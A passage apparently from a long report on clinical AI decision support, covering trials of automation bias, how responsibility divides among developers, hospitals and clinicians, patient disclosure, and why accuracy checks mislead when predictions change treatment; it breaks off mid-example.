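Kidney alerts may still do some good. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 41,837 patients, found no reduction in deaths but found that fewer kidney injuries progressed. A developer who reports only that doctors followed the software's advice has not shown that patients benefited. Without a comparison group, the developer has also not shown that the software changed what doctors did.

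### A prognosis with a prompt

Software can also change what doctors do without recommending a treatment. Oncologists often put off asking patients with advanced cancer what matters most to them, partly because they overestimate how long those patients will live. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy at nine cancer clinics in one American health system. An algorithm identified patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within six months. Their oncologists received a weekly list of upcoming appointments with these patients and a text message on the morning of each one, unless they opted out. A weekly email also compared each oncologist's rate of these conversations with those of colleagues.

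The study covered 20,506 patients, and the clinics adopted the change at different times, in random order. Oncologists recorded a conversation at 3.4% of appointments with high-risk patients before the change and at 13.5% afterwards. The rate was rising over time anyway, but after adjustment for this trend and for differences between clinics, the odds of a recorded conversation were 2.6 times as high after the change as before it. The effect lasted through the 40 weeks of the study.

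The algorithm accounts for only part of the increase in conversations. Conversations also became more common with patients it had not flagged, rising from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments, although oncologists received no text messages about those patients. The emails comparing oncologists with their colleagues probably explain some of the increase. No group in the trial received the predictions without the prompts, so the trial cannot show what effect the predictions would have had on their own.

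The share of patients who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last two weeks before they died also fell, from 10.4% before the change to 7.5%. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25, a much larger effect than the ratio of about 0.7 implied by the raw percentages, but only 24 patients in the comparison period had received such late treatment. Manz and colleagues found no difference in deaths in hospital or in the use of intensive care or hospices, and they did not measure patients' mood or quality of life. The intervention clearly got more oncologists to talk to their patients. Earlier research on such conversations suggests that this probably benefited the patients, but the trial did not establish that it did.

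### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers cannot knowingly give doctors bad advice about real patients, so they study automation bias with invented cases. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Each clinician made 17 choices, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation presented as coming from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and one in three was wrong.

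Five experts had rated every drug for every patient. A clinician scored 1 for choosing a drug the experts thought best, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

| Advice shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong, all types combined | 0.299 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, with an empty explanation that the advice used diagnostic codes | 0.311 |
| Wrong, with experts' rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.327 |
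| Wrong, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |

Clinicians scored 0.356 overall with advice and 0.357 without it. Correct advice raised their scores only slightly, a gain that could be due to chance, while wrong advice measurably lowered them, though the effect was small by convention (a standardised difference of 0.16). If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 0.667.

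Correct advice raised the score by 0.027 and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058, so a system would have to be right more than about 68% of the time to help clinicians on average. This is a rough estimate even here, and the figure will differ for other drugs and other doctors. But it shows why a hospital needs to know how its doctors respond to the software's errors as well as how often the errors occur.

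Explanations did not protect participants from wrong advice. Scores were lowest when wrong advice appeared beside four facts from the patient's history, the kind of explanation many commercial products give. Only with this type of explanation did wrong advice lower scores significantly below the score without advice. The differences between the types were not significant, so the experiment does not prove that this type lowers scores, but it also does not support a developer's claim that it raises them.

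Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. The familiar group was more confident, but its choices tended to be worse. Rejecting all advice avoids automation bias, but it also means rejecting good advice.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, in which 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patient cases on a computer. The doctors saw some cases without help, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, and some with doses suggested by the AI Clinician, the sepsis system. The AI's doses appeared either alone or with the measurements that had most influenced them.

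Doctors who saw the AI's dose prescribed fluids at rates that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those unaided doctors chose for the same patients. When the dose came with an explanation, the difference was 85 millilitres an hour, so the explanation did not increase the advice's influence. Seeing colleagues' doses had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it led to errors, because nobody knows the right dose for such patients and the advice was not deliberately wrong. It does show that doctors move towards a recommended dose even when the evidence for it is thin.

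Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, and enthusiasm for AI made no clear difference either. So a vendor's survey in which doctors praise the explanations is weak evidence that the explanations affect what they prescribe.

Doctors may be less careful at a computer than at a bedside. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment in a simulated intensive-care unit, where an AI gave doctors both safe and unsafe advice. Doctors changed their prescriptions after seeing the advice in 46% of 228 trials. The researchers found no significant link between how unusual a doctor's first dose was and how likely the doctor was to accept an unsafe suggestion, so hospitals have little reason to expect that training only doctors with unusual prescribing habits would solve the problem.

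The largest effects have been measured in diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

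Wrong advice did much more damage here than in Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment, perhaps partly because the radiologists had come to trust the software. Every suggestion was right on the first ten mammograms they saw, and the errors began only after that. Jacobs and colleagues attributed each recommendation to a different model so that their clinicians could not form an opinion of any of them. If trust does explain the difference, automation bias will be worst with software that is nearly always right, because its users have learned to stop checking. Short experiments with frequent errors would then underestimate the bias. This explanation is untested, and the difference between reading an image and choosing a drug may also have contributed.

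Neither Jacobs and colleagues nor Nagendran and colleagues varied how much time the doctors had, so their experiments do not test the FDA's assumption that urgency makes automation bias worse.

### Doctors who use language models

A language model can discuss a case at length, which might help a doctor more than a single line of advice, but might also make her more likely to accept a mistake. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises a randomised trial in which 92 doctors answered questions about managing patients in five written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on a marking scheme (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case than those who could not. In a similar trial on diagnosis with 50 doctors, the same model made no clear difference.

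GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models give much better advice, but it is harder to tell whether better advice improves patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one of the few trials that followed real patients. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, trained practitioners who do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, to work with or without a language model in the electronic record. The officers saw 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan primary care facilities between April and July 2025, and a panel of experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

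Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the language model and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, which is a reason to be careful with either figure. The researchers found no serious harm due to the software and concluded that any benefit was probably modest. Because failures were so rare, most patients would have recovered whatever the software advised, so a trial among sicker patients would better test its treatment advice.

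*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics, examined what clinicians did with individual pieces of advice. Doctors checked 1,469 records from 2024 and found that the model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of them, but that 7.8% contained actively harmful recommendations. Both figures can be correct only if a recommendation can follow the guidelines in general and still endanger a particular patient, so agreement with guidelines does not prove that a model is safe.

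Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, so they were not simply following the software. But 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final record, though some may have matched what the clinician had already written. In 118 encounters, the software led clinicians to remove a risk from their first notes. Whether patients benefited overall depends on how serious the added and removed errors were, which can't be determined by counting records.

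Language models do not always influence doctors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The specialists' notes on these patients were statistically indistinguishable from notes on other patients, and the treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers took this as evidence that the specialists were not copying the chatbot. The result is equally consistent with the specialists ignoring the chatbot, in which case its suggestions could neither harm nor help patients by changing their treatment.

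### A trial that separates risk from recommendation

None of these trials randomly assigned doctors to the same model with and without advice and then followed their patients. For the breast cancer tool, such a trial would need three groups of hospitals:

1. Usual care, in which the software runs in the background and oncologists see nothing.
2. Risk only, in which they see "Ten-year risk of recurrence: 20%".
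3. Risk with recommendation, in which they see the same figure and "add drug A".

Comparing the second group with the first shows whether the estimate helps, and comparing the third with the second shows what the advice adds. All three groups should get the same training and the same written policy on when to use drug A. Otherwise the trial would have the same problem as the Utrecht trial, where the group with recommendations also had a rule that the others lacked.

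The software should calculate and store both the risk and the recommendation for every woman, including those whose oncologists see neither. Researchers could then see how often oncologists do what the software advises without seeing the advice, as in the kidney trial with the undelivered notes, and compare women at the same predicted risk across the groups. Independent specialists could review a sample of the stored recommendations without knowing which group they came from. If oncologists in the third group prescribed drug A more often than the others in cases where the reviewers thought the drug was wrong, the trial would have measured automation bias in real practice without misleading anyone.

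The developer must not change the software during the trial, which takes some effort with a language model. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that ChatGPT answered the study's test question consistently until August 2023. By May 2024, newer versions sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days for a patient for whom the earlier version had recommended the emergency department.

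Assigning whole hospitals stops oncologists who see the advice from passing it to colleagues who do not, but it requires many more patients, because patients of the same team tend to have similar results. The Utrecht team calculated that it would need 295 patients per group if it randomised patients and 5,430 if it randomised anaesthetists. Results varied less between anaesthetists than the team had assumed, so about 1,300 would have been enough.

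A cheaper plan would move each hospital from usual care to risk estimates only and then to recommendations, starting on random dates. This works well for comparing software with no software, but poorly for comparing risk estimates only with recommendations, because every oncologist would have used the estimates for months before seeing a recommendation, much as the Utrecht anaesthetists had.

The main outcomes should be recurrence, serious side effects and quality of life among the women. Prescribing is quicker to measure, but the first nausea study and the kidney trials show how misleading it can be. Detecting a difference in recurrence requires a very large trial. Suppose 40% of women in the risk-only group take drug A and the recommendation raises this to 60%. If the drug lowers the risk of recurrence from 22% to 17%, the recommendation reduces the overall recurrence rate only from 20%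 to 19%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 25,000 women in each group and ten years of follow-up, before allowing for similarities among women treated at the same hospital.

Researchers could run a smaller trial by enrolling only women for whom the software recommends drug A and the oncologist had not planned it. Each oncologist would write down a provisional plan before seeing the software's output, and each enrolled woman would then be randomly assigned to have her oncologist shown either the recommendation or the risk alone. If the recommendation persuaded half of the oncologists to add the drug and the risk alone persuaded none, recurrences would fall from 22% to 19.5%, and about 4,100 women per group would be enough. The result would apply only to hospitals that also ask for a plan before showing the software's output, because an oncologist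 who has committed to a plan may be harder to sway than one who sees the advice first.

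## Dividing responsibility among developer, hospital and clinician

Suppose an oncologist follows the breast cancer tool's advice to add drug A, and the patient develops permanent numbness in her fingers. A later review finds that the drug could hardly have helped her. The developer trained the model, the hospital installed it and the oncologist signed the order, so each can blame the other two. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, asked a similar question about who is responsible. It listed the physician, the company that owns the algorithm and the people who built it, but not the hospital, which often has the most influence over how doctors use the software.

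### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible for a harm. The first is control: the person could have acted differently without undue burden, and doing so would have made a difference. The second is knowledge: the person knew what could go wrong or could have found out with reasonable effort. A doctor who never opened the instructions for use can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know about the warnings in them. Several people can meet both conditions. If two nurses each fail to check a patient's allergies, one nurse's failure doesn't reduce the other's blame.

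Habli, Lawton and Porter applied these conditions to the AI Clinician, the sepsis system, in *Artificial intelligence in health care: accountability and safety* (2020). They argued that such software weakens the clinician's control over a decision and her understanding of how it was reached, and that judgements of accountability should therefore include developers and safety engineers.

For the breast cancer tool, the answer depends on what went wrong.

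| What went wrong | Risk-only tool (version 1) | Single recommendation (version 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The model overestimates risk in women of her age | The developer could have found this by testing, and the hospital by checking its own results. The oncologist could not see it in one patient | The same, and the oncologist may not see the figure at all |
| The figures are right, but the drug is not worth its side effects to this woman | The oncologist, who did the weighing and could have asked her | Whoever set the threshold, and also the oncologist if she had the estimates and the time to ask |
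| Someone entered the wrong tumour size | The person who entered it, and the oncologist if the screen shows the inputs | The same, but a plausible instruction gives her less reason to look |

The developer is responsible for a bad model in both versions. The second row changes most, because in version 5 someone has already weighed benefit against harm, perhaps years earlier and without this patient in mind. The oncologist has the same formal power in both, since she must sign for every drug. Her practical control is weaker in version 5, because she cannot tell from "add drug A" whether the predicted benefit only just passed the threshold or was three times the threshold.

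### The doctor who signs

Medical regulators generally hold that the doctor who makes a decision remains responsible for it, whatever software she used. Australia's regulator, Ahpra, takes this position in *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* and tells practitioners to apply human judgement to any AI output. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, took a similar position in 2024 and added that doctors should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's advice. According to Medical Economics, a speaker on an AMA panel told doctors that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but he also called for mandatory transparency from developers.

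There are good reasons to hold the doctor responsible. The patient knows who her doctor is and can ask her for an explanation, and a doctor who expects to give one will probably examine the software's advice more carefully. Doctors also remain responsible for treatment when they rely on other tools they could not make or fully explain, such as blood tests.

If a laboratory swaps two blood samples and the result looks plausible, people blame the laboratory. The doctor is responsible if she relied on a result she had reason to doubt. By the same reasoning, an oncologist is responsible for deciding to rely on a software tool and for any error she could have noticed, but not for a calibration error that would take thousands of patients to detect. Holding her responsible for everything would also give the developer less reason to look for that error. Medical regulators can discipline doctors but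 usually have no power over software companies, so their rules are better read as describing the doctor's share of responsibility than as dividing all of it.

### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is held responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody meets these two conditions for some machines that learn from data. Such a machine may follow rules that no person wrote, and its makers cannot in principle predict everything it will do. Blaming them would then be unfair, and blaming the machine would make no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

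The AI Clinician seems to fit, since its algorithm derived the doses from patient records and the researchers could not have predicted the results.

People can be responsible for a risk without predicting the particular harm. The researchers chose the reward, the data and the states, and they could inspect all 750 recommended actions before any doctor saw one. They knew that some of the advice was based on few patients. Anyone who released the system at that point would be responsible for doing so, much as a drug company is responsible for a rate of side effects without knowing who will suffer them. Most clinical models also stop learning before they go on sale, so a developer can test exactly what the hospital will use.

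Matthias's argument applies more strongly to language models, because no one can test every question a doctor might ask, and a supplier may change a product's underlying model with little notice. Even then, someone decided to offer treatment advice without being able to test it fully. That leaves cases in which everyone took proper care and a patient was still harmed. Medicine has always had such cases, and the patient can be owed help and an explanation even if no one is to blame.

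### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that people will find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but an operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were used to the automation doing most of the flying, stalled the aircraft. In Elish's account, people focused on the pilots' errors and much less on a design that left them to take over at the worst moment.

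Lawton and colleagues argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024) that the usual arrangement, in which software recommends and a clinician decides, can reduce the clinician to a sense check on the software while she still carries the legal consequences. They think it also takes her away from what she does best, finding out what the patient wants. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told the trade magazine TechNation that it was "misguided" to place all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user, when the party at fault will often be the developer, vendor, implementer or buyer.

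Doctors are not always as powerless as Elish's idea of the crumple zone suggests. More than half of the Australian men with a positive result on Artera's prostate test went without hormone therapy, so the recommendation did not settle the decision. A doctor who ignores an allergy listed on the same screen as a recommendation has made an ordinary mistake, and calling her a crumple zone would excuse it. The idea is also a claim about who actually gets blamed, and there have been too few public cases involving clinical AI to know whether it is right.

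A workable test is whether a competent colleague, with the same screen and the same amount of time, would probably have caught the error. If so, the clinician shares responsibility, but if not, blaming her protects whoever designed the screen or decided how much time she had.

### Sharing responsibility by control

The remaining position is that each party is responsible for what it could control. This position fits the table above better than the other three do, and the AMA has adopted something close to it, but it has two weaknesses.

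A patient may face a developer, a cloud provider, a hospital and a doctor who each admit to a small share of the blame and dispute the rest. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A partial remedy is to make one party owe the patient a full account straight away, however the blame is later divided. The hospital is usually the best placed to give it, because it chose the software, holds the records and has a contract with the developer.

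The other weakness of basing responsibility on control is that a party can give up control on purpose. A developer can write in the licence that all decisions belong to the clinician, and a hospital can avoid learning about errors by never looking for them. Both would then bear less responsibility. A party that could have had control with reasonable effort, but chose not to, should therefore be held responsible as if it had it.

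On that basis, the hospital with the 15% protocol is mostly responsible for the numb fingers, because it never checked whether the drug helps women above the cut-off. The developer is also partly responsible, because its marketing encouraged this use. The oncologist's share depends on whether she had a real chance to notice how little this patient stood to gain.

### Whose values the ranking carries

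Rosalind McDougall's objection to software that ranks treatments applies even if the model is flawless. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), she used Watson for Oncology as her example. A ranking has to put some goal first, such as living as long as possible, but a patient may care more about staying at home or keeping the use of her hands. If the doctor and patient start from the software's ranking, they start from a goal the patient didn't choose. McDougall feared this would bring back paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what is best for the patient.

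In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), Ezio Di Nucci replied that Rosalind McDougall had confused giving evidence-based advice with making the decision. He argued that Watson gave advice, which the doctor and patient remained free to weigh as they liked. He also thought machine learning could make care more personal. One could add that doctors bring their own values to the consultation, often without noticing, whereas anyone with access to the software's code can read the thresholds set in it.

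Both replies are fair, but they do not remove the problem. Hospitals buy the software because its advice changes what doctors do. One developer's threshold affects patients in every hospital that uses the product, whereas a doctor's private leanings affect only her own patients. A patient can also ask her doctor to explain the choice of treatment and get an answer about values, but the software may offer only a list of studies.

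McDougall proposes designing software so that the patient's values shape the ranking. Suppose that, per 100 women, drug A prevents five recurrences and leaves ten women with lasting numbness, while drug B prevents four recurrences and leaves four women with lasting numbness. Let w be how bad a woman considers lasting numbness compared with a recurrence. The net benefit per 100 women is then 5 − 10w for drug A, 4 − 4w for drug B, and zero for standard treatment alone.

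| Weight on numbness (w) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Drug A (4.0) | Drug B (3.6) | Standard alone (0) |
| 0.3 | Drug B (2.8) | Drug A (2.0) | Standard alone (0) |
| 0.7 | Drug B (1.2) | Standard alone (0) | Drug A (−2.0) |
| 1.2 | Standard alone (0) | Drug B (−0.8) | Drug A (−7.0) |

The same predictions produce four different rankings. Drug A ranks first only if numbness is considered less than one-sixth as bad as a recurrence. A developer who makes the first row the default has decided for her how much numbness matters relative to a recurrence.

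The oncologist should ask about the patient's preferences before opening the results, because the patient's answers may drift towards the ranking if it appears first. She could ask whether the patient would accept a one-in-ten chance of lasting numbness to lower her risk of recurrence from 22% to 17%, and then vary the numbers until the patient hesitates.

It is hard to elicit how much weight a patient gives to avoiding permanent numbness, because answers depend on how the question is worded, few patients know what such numbness is like, and some would rather the doctor chose. A single number would look more precise than it is. The software could instead show how much the woman's weighting would have to change to alter the ranking, and present two drugs as tied when a small change would reverse their order. For a patient who does not want to answer, it could use a default weighting, provided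 that the screen labels it as a default and names whoever set it. Version 2 avoids most of these problems by leaving out the ranking, but it gives the oncologist more work.

### What each party has asked for

#### Doctors

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework on who should answer for failures of clinical AI. The framework gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools separate responsibilities. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues, in nearly the same words as the control condition, that doctors should not be expected to protect patients from harm by the software when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

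The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses require the customer to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, which can shift the cost of a modelling error to a hospital or practice that had no way to detect it.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires the use of a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to answer for the resulting errors. An earlier AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical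 News, held that whoever mandates the use of AI must take on all applicable liability, and that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

The shield depends heavily on what "as intended" means. If the developer instructs oncologists using version 5 to review each recommendation independently, a doctor who signs without reviewing has not used the tool as intended, and the shield would not cover her. The developer could give that instruction knowing that no clinic has time to follow it. The word "required" is just as ambiguous, since a ticked box makes an oncologist more likely to prescribe drug A without requiring her to.

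The AMA has an obvious interest in liability rules because patients sue its members. In its response to the White House's AI action plan, it argued that worry about liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt AI. But in June 2026 its delegates declared that AI should be an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, not an autonomous decision-maker. If doctors insist on making the final decision, they can't also disclaim responsibility for it. The two positions are consistent only if doctors remain responsible for what they are able to check, which is roughly what the October framework proposes.

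#### Hospitals

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups made a similar case in their October submissions to the FDA on generative AI. They want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other care organisations, filed recommendations. In an earlier round of comments, according to MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups had told the FDA that manufacturers should monitor AI devices after sale, and that many hospitals lack the resources to do it.

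The developer should be responsible for the model itself, because a small rural hospital cannot recalibrate a cancer model. But the developer may never learn about the 15% protocol or the ticked box, and it cannot see which patients were harmed by them. Hospitals save money when someone else is responsible for this work, but some of it has to stay with the hospital.

The hospital association urged the FDA to apply new monitoring standards only to AI-enabled devices and not to decision support that the 21st Century Cures Act excludes, according to 24x7, a magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment. It argued that monitoring lower-risk tools would divert attention from those tied directly to diagnosis or treatment. But a ranked list of cancer drugs is tied directly to treatment and can still fall under the exclusion. Neither the FDA nor the association's proposal would require the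 developer to monitor version 4, so it would go unmonitored unless the hospital did the work.

#### Developers

The trade groups AdvaMed and the Consumer Technology Association represent companies that would pay for monitoring generative AI devices. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating these devices and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk, Bettelheim reports. The Consumer Technology Association acknowledges that there are few established protocols for who should monitor such tools once they are in use. It favours partnerships between the agency, developers and health care organisations over burdensome mandates.

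The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include hospitals and developers, asked the FDA to consider the whole path from an output to a clinical action, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer". This is sensible, because an error that a specialist will catch is less dangerous than one that nobody will. But adding a doctor to the path would lower the risk a regulator assigns to the product, even if her review is only a formality. The developer would then get credit for a safeguard that does not work, and the doctor would get the blame when it fails. A regulator that accepts the Chamber's point should ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors.

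None of these organisations represents patients, who have the most to lose if responsibility is divided so finely that no one will explain what happened.

### Duties for three versions of the tool

The following division is a proposal based on control and knowledge, and local law may require something different.

| Duty | Risk only (version 1) | Ranked list (version 4) | Single recommendation (version 5) |
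|---|---|---|---|
| Validate | Developer tests calibration; hospital repeats the test on its own recent patients | Developer also tests whether the order survives other reasonable weights; an outside party checks | Developer shows that patients benefit when doctors follow the advice; an outside party checks; hospital runs the tool silently before launch |
| Set the threshold | Nobody, unless the hospital adds a treatment protocol, in which case a named committee does | Developer publishes the default weights; the patient's own weights replace them | A named hospital committee, within limits the developer has tested, with a middle band for the patient to decide |
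| Review the output | Clinician checks the inputs and whether the patient resembles those in the data | Clinician also looks for missing options and reasons to reject the first | Clinician forms a provisional view first, then compares it with the advice, the estimates and the alternatives |
| Record an override | Nothing to override; clinician records the reasons for treatment, including any departure from a protocol | Clinician records the choice and the main reason for it | Clinician records a reason for following or rejecting the advice; hospital reviews samples of both |
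| Inform the patient | Clinician gives the figure and explains which treatments past patients had | Clinician explains the options and whose values determined the order | Clinician discloses the recommendation, the alternatives and how close the case was; hospital supplies a written explanation |

Using an outside party, as in the first row, has some support from doctors. Hearing Review reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) wants third parties, not developers, to judge whether a clinical AI tool explains its outputs well enough. The AMA also holds that trade secrets must not override patients' right to transparency. Outside validation costs money, which is one reason to require more of it for version 5 than for version 1.

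Many systems require a reason only from doctors who disagree with the software, so agreeing is the quickest way to finish the form. The override row removes that incentive by requiring a reason in both cases, although busy doctors will soon just write "agree with AI". It might be better to ask those who agree which fact about the patient would have changed their decision.

### Telling the patient

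The AMA's principles call for disclosure when AI directly affects a patient's care, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *AMA unveils ethical framework for healthcare AI*. Ahpra also tells practitioners to inform patients, with the amount of detail depending on how they use the AI. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires practitioners to tell patients if they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations about treatment. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires a disclaimer on messages that generative AI has written about a patient's care, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them.

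The European AI Act will require hospitals to tell people when high-risk AI helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses that the Act lists separately. That list does not include medical devices such as the breast cancer tool.

The argument against routinely disclosing the use of such software is that doctors do not announce every calculator or textbook they consult, and patients who see the same notice at every visit will stop reading it. This argument has some merit, since a sentence in the admission papers saying that the hospital "may use AI" gives patients no useful information. Hospitals also should not use such a notice to shift responsibility for the software's errors to patients, as though patients had agreed to them.

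The patient needs to know whatever could change her choice. For version 1, this is mostly the number and its limits. For version 5, it includes that software proposed drug A, that drug B and standard treatment alone are also reasonable, and that someone else decided how much benefit is enough. Disclosure can also catch mistakes. A woman who hears that the tool counted four affected lymph nodes may remember that her surgeon said one.

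She can do much less with this information if it arrives in a letter after the oncologist has signed the order.

### What makes a review real

Nearly every arrangement described above assumes that a clinician will review the output. To review it meaningfully, she needs enough information to disagree with it. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* reports the AMA's view that this may include the grading of the medical evidence and its sources. She also needs to see the inputs and their dates. Bettelheim reports that the AMA has raised the case of a physician who may be unable to verify a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. In triage, software can misjudge the urgency of a case without any review, because the attending doctor does not yet know about the patient.

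The clinician also needs time and the authority to reject the software's advice. It helps if she knows something the software does not, such as how frail the patient looks or what the patient fears. A reviewer who sees only the data the software has already processed can do little except repeat the calculation. Explanations of the software's output cannot replace these conditions, because in experiments they have not reliably stopped doctors from following wrong advice.

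The override rate, meaning how often doctors reject the software's recommendations, is weak evidence of how well they review them, though hospitals often use it to judge review. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the oncologists in each of two departments reject 40. The override rate is 4% in both, even if one department rejected only wrong recommendations and the other only correct ones.

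| | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30 | 2 |
| Good advice rejected | 10 | 38 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 48 |

Both departments override 4% of recommendations. Oncologists in Department 1 catch most of the errors, but those in Department 2 do no better than if they rejected recommendations at random, and accepting every recommendation would be better for their patients. To tell the departments apart, a hospital has to ask independent specialists which recommendations were wrong, at least in a sample. A very low override rate is a warning sign, particularly when reviews take ten seconds, but it could also mean that the tool is nearly always right.

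If a hospital can't give its oncologists the time or information to catch errors, it should treat version 5 as version 6, in which the order is placed without review. The hospital would then need the evidence that version 6 requires, and the people who approved the software would have to answer for its decisions, whoever signs the order.

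## Monitoring a system whose advice changes the outcomes

A hospital that uses the breast cancer tool has to keep checking that it works. The usual check compares predictions with patients' outcomes, but it assumes that nobody acted on the predictions. It suits version 1, the bare risk, as long as doctors keep treating patients as they did before. Version 5, the single recommendation, is meant to change treatment, and the more it does so, the less useful its accuracy is for judging whether patients benefit.

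### Two misleading accuracy checks

Suppose one program alerts doctors to 1,000 patients and predicts a 30% risk of a serious complication for each. The doctors give them an effective treatment, and 20% have the complication. Another program predicts an 80% risk of death for each of 100 intensive-care patients. Their doctors conclude that treatment is futile and withdraw it, and 85% die.

| | Alert that triggers treatment | Prediction that ends treatment |
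|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate | 30% | 80% |
| Observed rate | 20% | 85% |
| How the model looks | Overestimates risk by half | Nearly accurate |
| What happened, if the prediction was right under earlier care | 100 complications prevented | Five extra deaths |

An analyst who saw only the first two rows would adjust the useful program and leave the harmful one unchanged. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 85% is roughly 77% to 91%, so the second program would pass a routine test. Adjusting the first program could also harm patients. If the analyst lowered its predictions to 20% and the alert fired only above 25%, the alerts would stop, the patients would go untreated, and the complication rate would return to 30%.

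The same figures also fit explanations less favorable to the software. Perhaps the 1,000 patients had a 20% risk all along and the treatment did nothing. Perhaps only 60% of the intensive-care patients would have died if treatment had continued, in which case withdrawing it killed 25 of them and made a bad prediction look accurate. The observed rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody knows what would have happened without the software.

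A real example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals have used. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The model may well be poor, but successful prevention can produce a similar figure. If a model flags 60 of 100 patients who are about to develop sepsis, and treatment prevents 40 of those cases, then the model never flagged 40 of the 60 remaining cases, or 67%. An evaluator has to find out whether doctors were acting on the alerts before using the 67% to judge the model.

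### How a harmful model keeps its score

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm a group of patients and still discriminate well afterwards. Their setup is deliberately simple. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, and the treatment and the outcome are also yes or no. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so exactly one of the two groups gets different care. The mix of patients stays the same.

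Their main example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. With invented figures, it runs as follows:

1. A cancer centre gives everyone radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 do.
2. Researchers build a model that correctly predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second.
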